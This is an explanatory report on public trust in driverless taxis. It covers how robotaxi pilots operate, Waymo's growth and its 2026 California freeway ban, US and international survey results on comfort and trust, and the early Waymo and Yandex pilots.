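# Public trust in driverless taxis and how robotaxi pilots build or erode it

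## What is a robotaxi pilot, and what does it mean to trust one?

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives within a set area, with or without an employee aboard. When nobody sits at the wheel, people also call it a driverless taxi. A pilot is a service that a company runs to test the technology and the public's response to it, with limits on the area, the riders, the hours or the permit. Since the first pilots of the late 2010s, a handful of companies in the United States and China have gone from test drives with engineers to carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week. Robotaxis are the first automated vehicles that large numbers of people can ride in, encounter on the street and read about, so public opinion of automated driving depends a good deal on how these services perform.

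The largest US operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as a project inside Google and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), said the company's mission is to be "the world's most trusted driver". Whether pilots build that trust depends on what the services do and on what counts as trust.

### How a ride works

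The rider enters a destination in an app and sees a price. Waymo takes bookings through its own app and, in some cities, through Uber, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The trip must start and end inside the service area, which in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026, as Waymo announced when it added the city's airport. An empty car then drives itself to a pickup point, which may be a short walk away because the car needs a suitable place to stop. At the Las Vegas airport, it uses zones reserved for autonomous vehicles. The rider unlocks the car with the phone, fastens the seat belt and presses a button to start. A screen shows the route and the vehicles and people that the sensors have detected. The rider can call a support agent or tell the car to pull over, but cannot drive. After the drop-off, the car leaves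 for its next passenger or a depot.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which covers most driver-assistance systems in private cars, a human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the software drives but may prompt the human to take over. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within set conditions and must handle its own failures, for instance by pulling over, without relying on anyone in the car. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, can include a mapped area, certain types of road, a range of speeds and certain kinds of weather. Level 5 would remove these conditions. Waymo describes its service as Level 4.

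Level 4 cars still sometimes need human help. In remote assistance, staff outside the car advise it or help its passengers when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. A remote assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked truck, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. SAE classes steering a car from a distance separately, as remote driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed figures from the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates passenger services. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in California, or about 4 for every 100 rides. A passenger's chance of experiencing one is probably nearer 2 in 100, because the cars drove almost half of their miles without a rider and the stops appear to rise with miles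 driven.

### From safety driver to paying public

A company normally starts in a new city with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can take over. In this first stage, Waymo maps the streets and runs tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's wider process also includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads.

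The big step in a pilot is removing the safety driver. At Waymo, Peña told the Senate, the leads of twelve safety assessment methods each compare the system with a set of acceptance criteria. A committee of senior managers combines their findings into a recommendation, and a board made up of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives then decides. All of these people work for Waymo. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, has audited the company's safety case program and confirmed that it follows industry standards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The audit covered how Waymo builds that argument and did not judge whether the cars are ready for a given city.

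Companies usually offer driverless rides first to employees, then to invited members of the public, and finally to anyone with the app. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) reported in early March that Waymo would invite selected app users in San Antonio. Waymo opened the service there to everyone on October 14, about seven months later.

Governments may add their own steps. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, while the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A company can also return to an earlier stage. Waymo began offering California passengers freeway trips in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones and gradually resumed them from late July. On November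 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo has gone back to putting specialists behind the wheel for freeway tests elsewhere, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

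Waymo no longer describes its US service as a trial; Peña called it a "scaled commercial reality". The word "pilot" only loosely fits a paid service in fifteen cities, but service areas, invitation lists and permits that a regulator can change at short notice still shape what the public sees of it.

### The size of the industry in late 2026

At the end of October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had roughly 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf reports both fleet figures in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing a report by the news site Semafor that relied on people familiar with the plans.

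Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. According to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, it gave 50,000 a week in May 2024 and had reached 500,000 by the spring of 2026, so the published figure has moved little since then. California's data are firmer because the company has to file them with the regulator. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, its busiest month in the state. If the national total is close to half a million, California accounts for about seven in ten rides, so most of Americans' experience as robotaxi passengers still comes from that state.

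Other operators include Tesla, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals. Baidu's Apollo Go, whose best-known service is in the Chinese city of Wuhan, reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai runs paid driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide, another Chinese company, started commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi with Uber in November 2025. Peña told the Senate that only Waymo offers Level 4 trips to the public at scale, which is hard to reconcile with Baidu's figure. In the same testimony, Peña acknowledged that Chinese companies run the largest fleets after Waymo's.

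### What trust means

The most widely used account of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control that party. By this definition, passengers trust a robotaxi when they are willing to depend on the car and its operator even though they could be harmed and cannot check or control what either does. The same applies to a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing as a driverless car approaches.

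Mayer and colleagues argued that people judge whether to trust someone on three grounds. One is ability, which means competence at a specific task. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, which gave people a reason to doubt the cars' ability around roadworks. The incident is much weaker evidence about how the same cars handle an ordinary junction.

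Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do right by you, apart from any profit. A car has no wishes, so people have to judge the company instead. Waymo worked with disability groups to develop audio cues and custom honks that help blind riders find their car and follow the trip. A blind rider could reasonably take this as a sign of care, while a sceptic could answer that the features also bring in customers, and that Peña described them while asking Congress for favourable legislation. Benevolence is the hardest ground for trust to establish because outsiders have to infer the company's motives.

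Integrity means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable, such as honesty and keeping one's word. Remote assistance is a good test of a company's integrity. According to Nusca, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, believes that companies could earn more trust by being open about the technology's limits, including the role of remote staff, instead of presenting it as a finished product. Riders may think nothing of remote staff if they hear about them from the company, but if they find out from an exposé, they may wonder what else the company has left out.

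One event can weaken more than one ground for trust. The DMV imposed its November order after Waymo had made corrective changes and its cars had kept entering construction zones. An engineer might see a hard technical problem that needs another attempt (ability), while a resident might see a company that said it had fixed the problem when it hadn't (integrity).

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, while people who trust it too little give up its benefits. Lee and See added that good trust is also specific, which means it differs from one function to another and changes when the system changes.

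If Waymo's figures for its overall crash record hold up, a San Francisco resident who rode across town without worry in autumn 2026 but hesitated over a freeway trip through roadworks would have had well-calibrated trust. Refusing every ride because of the freeway incidents would have been too little trust, and assuming that the car could cope with anything would have been too much. Reimer sees too much trust as common, and said that people get in expecting the technology to work perfectly when they shouldn't.

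Calibrating trust is difficult because a ride gives the passenger little evidence of how safe the car is. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact however minor, and the average ride with a passenger aboard was 4.25 miles long. At that rate, a passenger would be in a collision about once in 39,000 rides, which is more than fifty years of taking two rides a day. A car several times more dangerous would feel much the same to ride in, so passengers must rely on other people's evidence or on cues such as smooth braking, which may have little to do with the risk of a serious crash.

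### Trust, comfort, acceptance and use

Researchers and journalists often use "trust" for several related things. Comfort is how at ease a person feels or expects to feel in or near a driverless car, and most surveys ask about this. Acceptance is approval of the service, or at least a readiness to let it operate. Use is taking rides. Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguished trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it, which also depends on how large the risk seems and what the person could gain.

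People can ride in a robotaxi without trusting it. An employee whose firm books travel through Waymo's business service may get in because the trip is paid for, and spend it watching the road. Someone leaving a bar at two in the morning may take a robotaxi because no other car is available. People may also trust robotaxis before they can ride in one. Waymo does not plan to carry its first passengers in Toronto until 2028, so a resident who would happily ride cannot yet show that trust by doing so. Acceptance can also differ from trust, since a voter who would never get into a robotaxi may see no reason to stop other people from using them.

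Ride counts are therefore poor evidence of trust. By Hubbard's calculation, Waymo's California rides averaged around 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, about 9% below June, and then jumped to 357,000 in September. The dip coincided with the pause in freeway service, when many trips took longer or made less sense, so ridership could have fallen even if nobody had lost confidence in the cars.

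### Three publics and four ways to reach them

Unlike riders, the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who share the street with the cars do not choose to take part in a pilot. They need to trust that a car will detect them and give way. Often the car they meet is empty, since Waymo's fleet drove 47.9% of its California miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026. Citizens are the third public. They decide whether the service may run, through elections, hearings and the agencies that answer to their representatives, and they may care about jobs or congestion as much as safety. The same person can belong to all three groups, and can trust the cars as a passenger while distrusting the company as a voter.

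These publics encounter a pilot by riding in the cars, seeing them on the street, following the news (including videos shared online) and hearing about official decisions. In November 2026, one incident reached people in several of these ways. A driver on Highway 280 in San Francisco filmed a Waymo trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The video spread widely, and the DMV cited the incident when it declared the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, although Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only in California. Passengers in Phoenix lost freeway rides because of an incident in San Francisco, and most people who heard about it had never been in one of the cars. Passengers mostly experience uneventful trips, while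 people learn about the rare failures from news and official orders, so a regular passenger and a regular newspaper reader can form very different views of the same fleet.

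## How many people trust driverless taxis, and is the share rising?

Most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car, so surveys mostly record how people expect a ride to feel. About a quarter of US adults say they would be comfortable as passengers, and the share who say they would "trust" the car is usually smaller. Surveys that go back several years show no lasting rise up to 2025. But the polling company YouGov found more enthusiasm in May 2026 than in September 2025, and the increase is probably too large to be due to chance.

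### US surveys in 2026

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23, 2026, and asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all".

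In February and March, researchers on the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey asked 8,567 adults a similar question about four situations, with answers on a five-point scale. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports that 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle, 24.5% driving alongside one and 22.0% walking or cycling near one. Only 16.1% would be comfortable sharing a ride with strangers, a lower figure that probably reflects discomfort with strangers more than with the software.

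Most of the gap between Pew's 7% and the Heartbeat survey's 24.7% comes from how the researchers grouped the answers. Batur and Pendyala's Heartbeat figure includes people who said "somewhat comfortable". Including them in Pew's figure raises it to 23%, within two percentage points of the Heartbeat result.

### Why the figures differ

The share of people reported to trust driverless taxis can depend on the wording of the question, even when the same people answer. On August 29, 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 US adults several questions about driverless taxis. Twenty-two percent said they would trust one "a great deal" (4%) or "a fair amount" (18%). Forty percent said they would be comfortable in one, including 29% who would be comfortable only in good weather and 11% in any conditions. Asked to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, 9% chose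 the driverless one.

Trust, comfort and willingness to ride are separate, and people answer questions about them differently. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that in May 2026, 36% of people had ridden in a driverless car or would want to, but only 29% said they would feel safe as a passenger. At least 7% of the sample were therefore willing to ride, or already had, without saying they would feel safe. The answer "enthusiastic" is an even less direct measure of trust, because YouGov asks about the development of the technology rather than about riding in a car.

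The answers a poll offers also affect its results. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, sorts people into those who would trust a self-driving vehicle, those who would be afraid to ride in one and those who are unsure. In its 2025 survey of 888 adults, 13% would trust the vehicle, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. KQAK's *AAA*, a radio station's summary, reports that 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure. Someone with mild confidence might choose "a fair amount" in YouGov's poll and "unsure" in AAA's.

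JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed only vehicle owners, so it leaves out people without a car, who may have more use for a taxi. Fewer than one in four of the 2,898 respondents would be comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. Trust also varied by task, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food but only 31% to transport children.

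| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Favourable answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, reported by Bishop | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Comfortable riding in a driverless car | 23%, or 7% without "somewhat" |
| Heartbeat survey, reported by Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | Comfortable riding alone in one | 24.7% |
| JD Power | April 2026 | 2,898 vehicle owners | Comfortable riding in one | Under 25% |
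| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | Would feel safe as a passenger | 29% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | Enthusiastic about their development | 32% |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,002 adults | Would trust a driverless taxi | 22% |
| AAA, reported by Kelley Blue Book | 2025 | 888 adults | Would trust a self-driving vehicle | 13% |

People may also have different vehicles in mind when they answer. JD Power found that 58% of vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that 22% of Americans in AAA's 2023 survey expected driver support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. The share of adults who say they have ridden in a driverless car also varies by survey, from 4% in YouGov's May poll and 5% in Pew's to 7% in the Heartbeat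 survey and about 10% in a Gallup survey that Gizmodo reported. Some respondents in the surveys with higher figures may be counting trips in a private car with driver assistance.

### The long-running surveys

AAA has surveyed people about their fear of self-driving cars for about a decade. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% were afraid to ride in one in early 2017. The share fell to 63% late that year, then rose to 73% in 2018 after several well-publicised crashes, two of them fatal, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports 71% in the next survey. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. The share was 61% in 2025.

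Whether fear is rising or falling in this series depends on the starting year. Fear fell by 17 points between early 2017 and 2025, barely changed between late 2017 and 2025, and rose by six points between 2022 and 2025. The answers other than "afraid" make the long comparison even harder, because those for 2018 come from Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, and the "unsure" figures for 2022 and 2023 were calculated by subtracting the other answers from the total.

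| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Between 2018 and 2025, fear and trust both fell while the "unsure" group almost quadrupled. Many people may have become less certain as driverless cars turned from an idea into a service, but a change in survey method could have had the same effect. AAA interviewed 1,014 adults by telephone in 2018 and used a survey panel in 2025. Telephone interviewers often record "unsure" only when someone volunteers it, whereas an online form usually lists it as an option. The figures from 2022 onwards are safer to compare. They show a sharp loss of confidence in 2023 and a partial recovery by 2025.

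The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA set up, runs a separate yearly survey with random sampling and consistent questions. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined over those years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways increased. Drivers also came to prefer Level 2 driver assistance and to trust it more, so Americans did not simply turn against automation in general.

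The foundation's analysis covers only licensed drivers who reported at least some familiarity with vehicle automation, and that group has probably changed. In 2019, a driver who knew about automation was more likely to be an enthusiast. By 2025, years of news coverage had familiarized many people with it who had no special interest in the subject. This shift could lower the group's average comfort even if nobody changed their mind, although the explanation would also have to be consistent with the rise in comfort with trains.

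JD Power's Mobility Confidence Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. The index combines seven measures, including comfort with self-driving trucks and interest in buying a self-driving vehicle, so it is not a percentage of people, and it could stay flat even if comfort with robotaxis rose. Bryan Reimer of MIT, whose research group worked on the study, concluded that consumers were learning more about automated vehicles without becoming more confident in them.

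Gallup found just as little change in the share of Americans who want a driverless vehicle of their own. In April 2026, 19% said they would want to own or lease one if it were available in the next 20 years, the same share as in 2018, according to UPI (2026). A person could want to hire a driverless car without wanting to own one, so this is weaker evidence about robotaxis than about self-driving cars in general.

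### Did enthusiasm rise in 2026?

In two polls, YouGov asked, "How enthusiastic are you, if at all, about the development of driverless cars?" The share who were very or somewhat enthusiastic rose from 25% in September 2025 to 32% in May 2026. In the first poll, *Driverless Cars* (2025), 7% of 1,164 adult citizens were very enthusiastic and 18% somewhat enthusiastic. In the second, which had 1,112 respondents, the figures were 11% and 21%.

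Both polls have a margin of error, which is the range within which a sample's result will usually fall around the true figure if the sampling is random. It was 3.7 points in September and 3.9 in May. The first result might be too low while the second is too high, so the change between them has a larger margin than either poll alone. To find it, square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

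√(3.7² + 3.9²) = √28.9 ≈ 5.4 points

The seven-point rise is larger than the 95% margin of error for the change, 5.4 points, so it is distinguishable from sampling noise. The true change is plausibly between about 1.6 and 12.4 points. If opinion had not changed, two random samples would differ by seven points or more only about 1% of the time.

The September range (21.3% to 28.7%) and the May range (28.1% to 35.9%) overlap slightly, but that does not mean the share stayed the same. Treating any overlap as no change is too strict a test, because an unchanged share would require both polls to be wrong by nearly their full margins in opposite directions.

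The comparison still warrants caution. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded gap between the two samples could be five to nine points, and five would fall just short of the combined margin of error. YouGov also draws its respondents from a volunteer panel, and the margin of error accounts for chance but not for how volunteers differ from everyone else. If that bias stays about the same, it affects the change between polls less than the percentage in either one. YouGov added region to its weighting in May, but this probably made little difference because about the same share of respondents in both polls lived in the West, the most enthusiastic region.

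Other answers moved in the same direction. Support for allowing driverless taxis in people's own city or town rose from 24% to 31%, and the share worried about driverless cars fell from 75% to 69%. The share who would feel safe as a passenger rose from 25% to 29%, which is within the combined margin of error. These answers come from the same two samples as the rise in enthusiasm, so they do not independently confirm it. If the May sample included more people who like new technology, all the answers would have shifted together. Taken at face value, approval of the technology rose more clearly than feeling safe as a passenger, which is the closest of these measures to trust.

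The same method can be used to test AAA's increase in trust from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, which Kelley Blue Book called good news for the industry. AAA's margin of error of 4.4 points applies to results near 50%, and the margin is smaller for results near zero. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the margin for the change between the two years is about 3.9 points. The four-point rise is only about 0.1 points larger than that, a gap that rounding could explain.

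By the autumn of 2026, the signs were mixed. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported that Americans were warming to self-driving cars. In October, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* showed that the company's impression score (the balance of positive and negative feeling about a brand) had declined among Americans, while consideration (how many people would think of using it) had accelerated. Consideration can rise as a service reaches more cities, even while its reputation gets worse. Both reports came before California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November.

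### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britons are somewhat more wary than Americans. YouGov put its driverless taxi questions to 1,000 British adults on October 14, 2025, about six weeks after the US poll. Seventeen percent would trust one a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 22% in the US, and 59% would not be comfortable in one under any circumstances, compared with 53%. These gaps of five and six points are modest but real, since each poll has a margin of about three points and the combined margin is 4.2. Britons were also more wary in about 2021, when YouGov found that 62% of consumers in the UK and 58% in the US were nervous about driverless vehicles.

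YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found in November 2026 that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that Londoners were mostly uncomfortable too, but tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

Results vary more among polls that ask whether to allow the cars. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads. 20% said yes, 62% said no and 18% did not know. Two months earlier, the polling firm OpinionWay surveyed 8,418 adults in nine European capitals for Clean Cities, a group that campaigns for public transport, walking and cycling. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reports that 37% supported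 autonomous vehicles, 35% opposed them and 28% were undecided. Support was highest in Sofia, at 48%. In London, 38% were opposed.

London is more favourable to driverless taxis than Britain as a whole because big cities have more young adults, but that alone is unlikely to explain why 38% were opposed in London and 62% across Britain. YouGov also specified that the cars would have no human driver on board and asked about roads across the country. A Londoner could accept robotaxis in the city but object to driverless cars on every British road.

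Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* covers a survey of more than 5,000 people in six European countries, which the Chinese carmaker XPeng commissioned. It reports that 13% of Europeans would trust an autonomous car enough to travel without a driver at the wheel, but also that 63% of people in Spain and 34% in the UK would travel in an autonomous car. If the six national samples were of similar size, Spain and the UK alone would bring the average to 16%, even if nobody in the other four countries agreed. The national figures almost certainly come from a question that was easier to say yes to, perhaps one that allowed for a driver who could take over, so they are not directly comparable with the 13%.

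The International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes, asked about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) counted answers of 0 to 3 on a 0 to 10 scale as uncomfortable, and on average 57% of people gave such an answer. People in the Philippines were the most uneasy. Americans were also more uneasy than average, while the Japanese and South Koreans were less so. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in the attitudes to AI that the researchers examined, so two people from the same country are likely to differ far more than two national averages do.

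### Why do people in China report more trust?

Mainland China was not among those 29 countries, but it ranks high in several other surveys. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported research by the consulting firm Deloitte in which Chinese respondents trusted autonomous vehicles the most of six countries, by a large margin. *Cross country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems*, a study of 7,896 people in eight countries, found the highest willingness in China and the lowest in the UK. The study covered Level 3 systems, which may need a human driver to take over, so it is less direct evidence about robotaxis.

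The 2024 Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence survey asked people how much they trust self-driving cars. Nana Bianca's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?* reproduces the results, of which these are a selection:

| Country | A great deal | A lot | A little | Not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 8% | 47% | 35% | 10% |
| India | 22% | 29% | 35% | 14% |
| United States | 6% | 13% | 30% | 51% |
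| United Kingdom | 4% | 10% | 34% | 52% |
| Japan | 2% | 12% | 65% | 21% |

Greater contact with driverless taxis is a poor explanation for China's higher national figures. When the World Economic Forum suggested that free rides might encourage Beijing residents to try Baidu's driverless taxis, Baidu was testing in only two districts of the city, and Deloitte had already found a large Chinese lead. India had no commercial robotaxi service in 2024, but 51% of its respondents trusted self-driving cars a great deal or a lot, compared with 55% in China and 19% in the US, which had some of the world's most extensive services.

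The World Economic Forum also pointed to fatal accidents during trials in the US and Europe. Crashes may well have hurt trust in the US, but the British public was just as sceptical in 2024, when Britain had no driverless taxi service. Crashes are also reported abroad, so Chinese respondents would have heard about some of the same accidents. Deloitte found that concern rose in China in 2020.

General attitudes to technology and traffic may explain more. The eight-country study examined people's interest in technology, their driving skills and how they perceive traffic in their country. A person who likes new devices or finds local traffic chaotic has more reason to let software drive. This would fit the high trust in China and India, but not all fast-growing economies have high trust. In South Africa, 39% of people did not trust self-driving cars at all, and people in the Philippines were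 the most uneasy in the 29-country survey.

Part of the gap may come from who takes the surveys. International polls often recruit online, and where internet use or panel membership is less evenly spread, respondents tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Those groups are also more favourable in the US. Batur and Pendyala found that Americans with graduate degrees were about three times as likely to be comfortable around autonomous vehicles as those with a high school education or less. A Chinese sample with too many graduates could therefore substantially overstate national trust.

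People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Japan and the UK both have 14% in the two most trusting categories, but the British were more than twice as likely to answer "not at all". Most Japanese respondents chose "a little", which fits their relatively relaxed answers in the 29-country survey. A similar reluctance to choose extreme answers could make the Chinese look less hostile than they are, but it would not explain why 47% of them chose "a lot" when only 12% of the Japanese did. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and an ordinary opinion poll cannot detect this.

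China probably does lead in trust, since surveys from different years with different questions show it ahead. The size of the lead is much less certain. The gap between China and the US is two points for the answer "a great deal", 36 points when "a lot" is included and 41 points for "not at all". These figures are not corrected for the kinds of people who answered.

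## What did the first pilots by Waymo, Yandex with Hyundai, and Didi offer the public?

Few people who answer surveys about driverless cars have ridden in one. Between 2017 and 2020, three companies began offering rides to small groups of residents: Waymo in the suburbs of Phoenix, the Russian technology company Yandex in the university city of Innopolis, and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi in a suburb of Shanghai. All three pilots began with free rides and an employee in the car. Waymo's is the best documented, although its early riders had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

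### Waymo in Phoenix

In April 2017, Waymo invited residents of the Phoenix area to apply for its early rider programme. Fortune (2017) reported that a handful of families had already been using the cars for two months. Waymo (2017) planned to accept hundreds more people. Riders could call a minivan at any hour within an area about twice the size of San Francisco. The company wanted to learn where people would go, how they would communicate with the car, and what information and controls they would want inside.

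Waymo chose participants by looking at the trips they wanted to take and their commitment to making the service their main form of transport, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo offers free rides in Arizona* (2017). The Drive's *Waymo Now Giving Self-Driving Car Rides to the Public in Phoenix* reported that a Waymo engineer sat behind the wheel of every car.

After a year, Waymo's pilot had more than 400 riders, from households with members aged 9 to 69 (Waymo, 2018). One rider, Neha, had avoided driving since witnessing a fatal crash and now commuted in a Waymo. Her story suggests that someone anxious about driving can come to depend on an automated car, but Waymo chose which riders to feature.

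In December 2018, Waymo launched a commercial service, Waymo One. It invited early riders first, showed them a price before each trip and kept trained drivers in the cars (Waymo, 2018). One customer typically paid $5.99 to reach a grocery store four or five miles away, according to Business Insider's *Waymo One passengers reveal what it's really like to ride*. VentureBeat reported that Waymo had more than 1,000 riders and 600 cars by July 2019.

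Waymo took longer to remove the safety driver than the first announcements suggested. Fortune (2018) reported in March that Waymo was starting to carry early riders with nobody at the wheel. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that a few hundred early riders began taking these rides in the summer of 2019.

### What Waymo's riders could say

Waymo's early riders signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from discussing their rides in public. Futurism's *A Waymo Rider Talked Publicly About the Service* reports that Michael Richardson, a technologist, took two round trips in autumn 2018. He then gave an interview to the news site Ars Technica, mistakenly believing that Waymo had lifted the agreement. Waymo let the interview run and promised not to take legal action.

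Richardson was impressed by how well the car got around, but criticised the small service area, restricted pickup points, indirect routes and prices higher than Uber's and Lyft's. Richardson also remembered safety drivers taking over several times, but Waymo's records showed only one takeover, and Richardson conceded the memory might be wrong. Readers could not check either version because Waymo held the records.

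While these agreements were in force, Waymo published riders' praise on its own blog. In August 2018, for example, it ran an interview with a rider who felt safer in a car that could not get tired or distracted (Waymo, 2018). The public therefore heard mostly from riders whom Waymo had selected for both the programme and the blog.

Waymo had business reasons for secrecy, since passengers in a prototype may see things that competitors would like to know. Joel Ricks, a student who films his rides, agreed not to publish one video because it accidentally showed a possible trade secret. But secrecy also limited the company's publicity. In January 2020, Ricks heard Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, complain that nobody was sharing their rides on social media. Ricks replied on Twitter that riders were not allowed to, and two months later Waymo lifted his confidentiality agreement, according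 to The Next Web's *What’s it like being a passenger in a self-driving taxi?* (2021).

Waymo planned to drop the restriction for customers who moved to Waymo One, but kept it for early riders who took driverless trips. Waymo (2020) disclosed that these trips made up 5 to 10% of its rides in 2020. Until October of that year, therefore, nearly all the customers who had ridden with nobody at the wheel were not free to describe the experience.

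On October 8, 2020, after a pandemic pause of about seven months, Waymo opened driverless rides to all Waymo One customers and encouraged them to share the experience. New customers could join over the following weeks. That month, Waymo also explained its safety practices in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) and published an analysis of 6.1 million miles of driving. *We spent two days riding Waymo's driverless taxis*, by Duffy, reports that the analysis covered 47 collisions and other contacts, 18 on the road and 29 in simulation. Waymo attributed nearly all of them to human error and reported no severe injuries.

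Riders were now allowed to speak publicly, but few regular riders had documented their trips by June 2021, when Duffy took ten rides and Waymo was giving hundreds a week. Ricks was the main exception, with more than 160 rides, often on routes chosen to get the car stuck. In one of his most widely viewed videos, a Waymo stopped in a construction zone, blocked traffic and then drove off when a company crew came to retrieve it.

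Waymo again used non-disclosure agreements when it expanded into downtown Phoenix. According to The Robot Report, the "trusted testers" who could take driverless rides there before the general public signed them.

### From Yandex to Avride

Yandex began its pilot in Innopolis in August 2018 with two cars and about 100 volunteer passengers. They ordered free rides through a Telegram chatbot and could travel between set destinations, including the university, the stadium and a business centre. A safety engineer rode in the passenger seat. Yandex wanted to help the public adopt driverless technology as well as test it, and announced no restriction on what riders could say (Yandex, 2018). Innopolis was a favourable place to start because the city was built around a technology university.

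In March 2019, Yandex signed an agreement with Hyundai Mobis, the parts maker in the Hyundai group. By July, the two companies had built a self-driving Hyundai Sonata. They planned to test 100 cars on public roads in Moscow by the end of the year, according to Kwak's *Hyundai Mobis, Yandex unveil self-driving robotaxi*. Yandex said its autonomous taxis had given more than 2,000 rides by July, all with safety drivers. The rides were free and the pool of riders was small, so a few enthusiasts could have taken many of them.

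A fourth generation of cars followed in June 2020, with more cameras and sensors repositioned to detect pedestrians better. The companies planned to have more than 100 Sonatas by the end of the year and to use some in Innopolis, according to *Moscow testbed for Yandex/Hyundai AV* (Muir, 2020).

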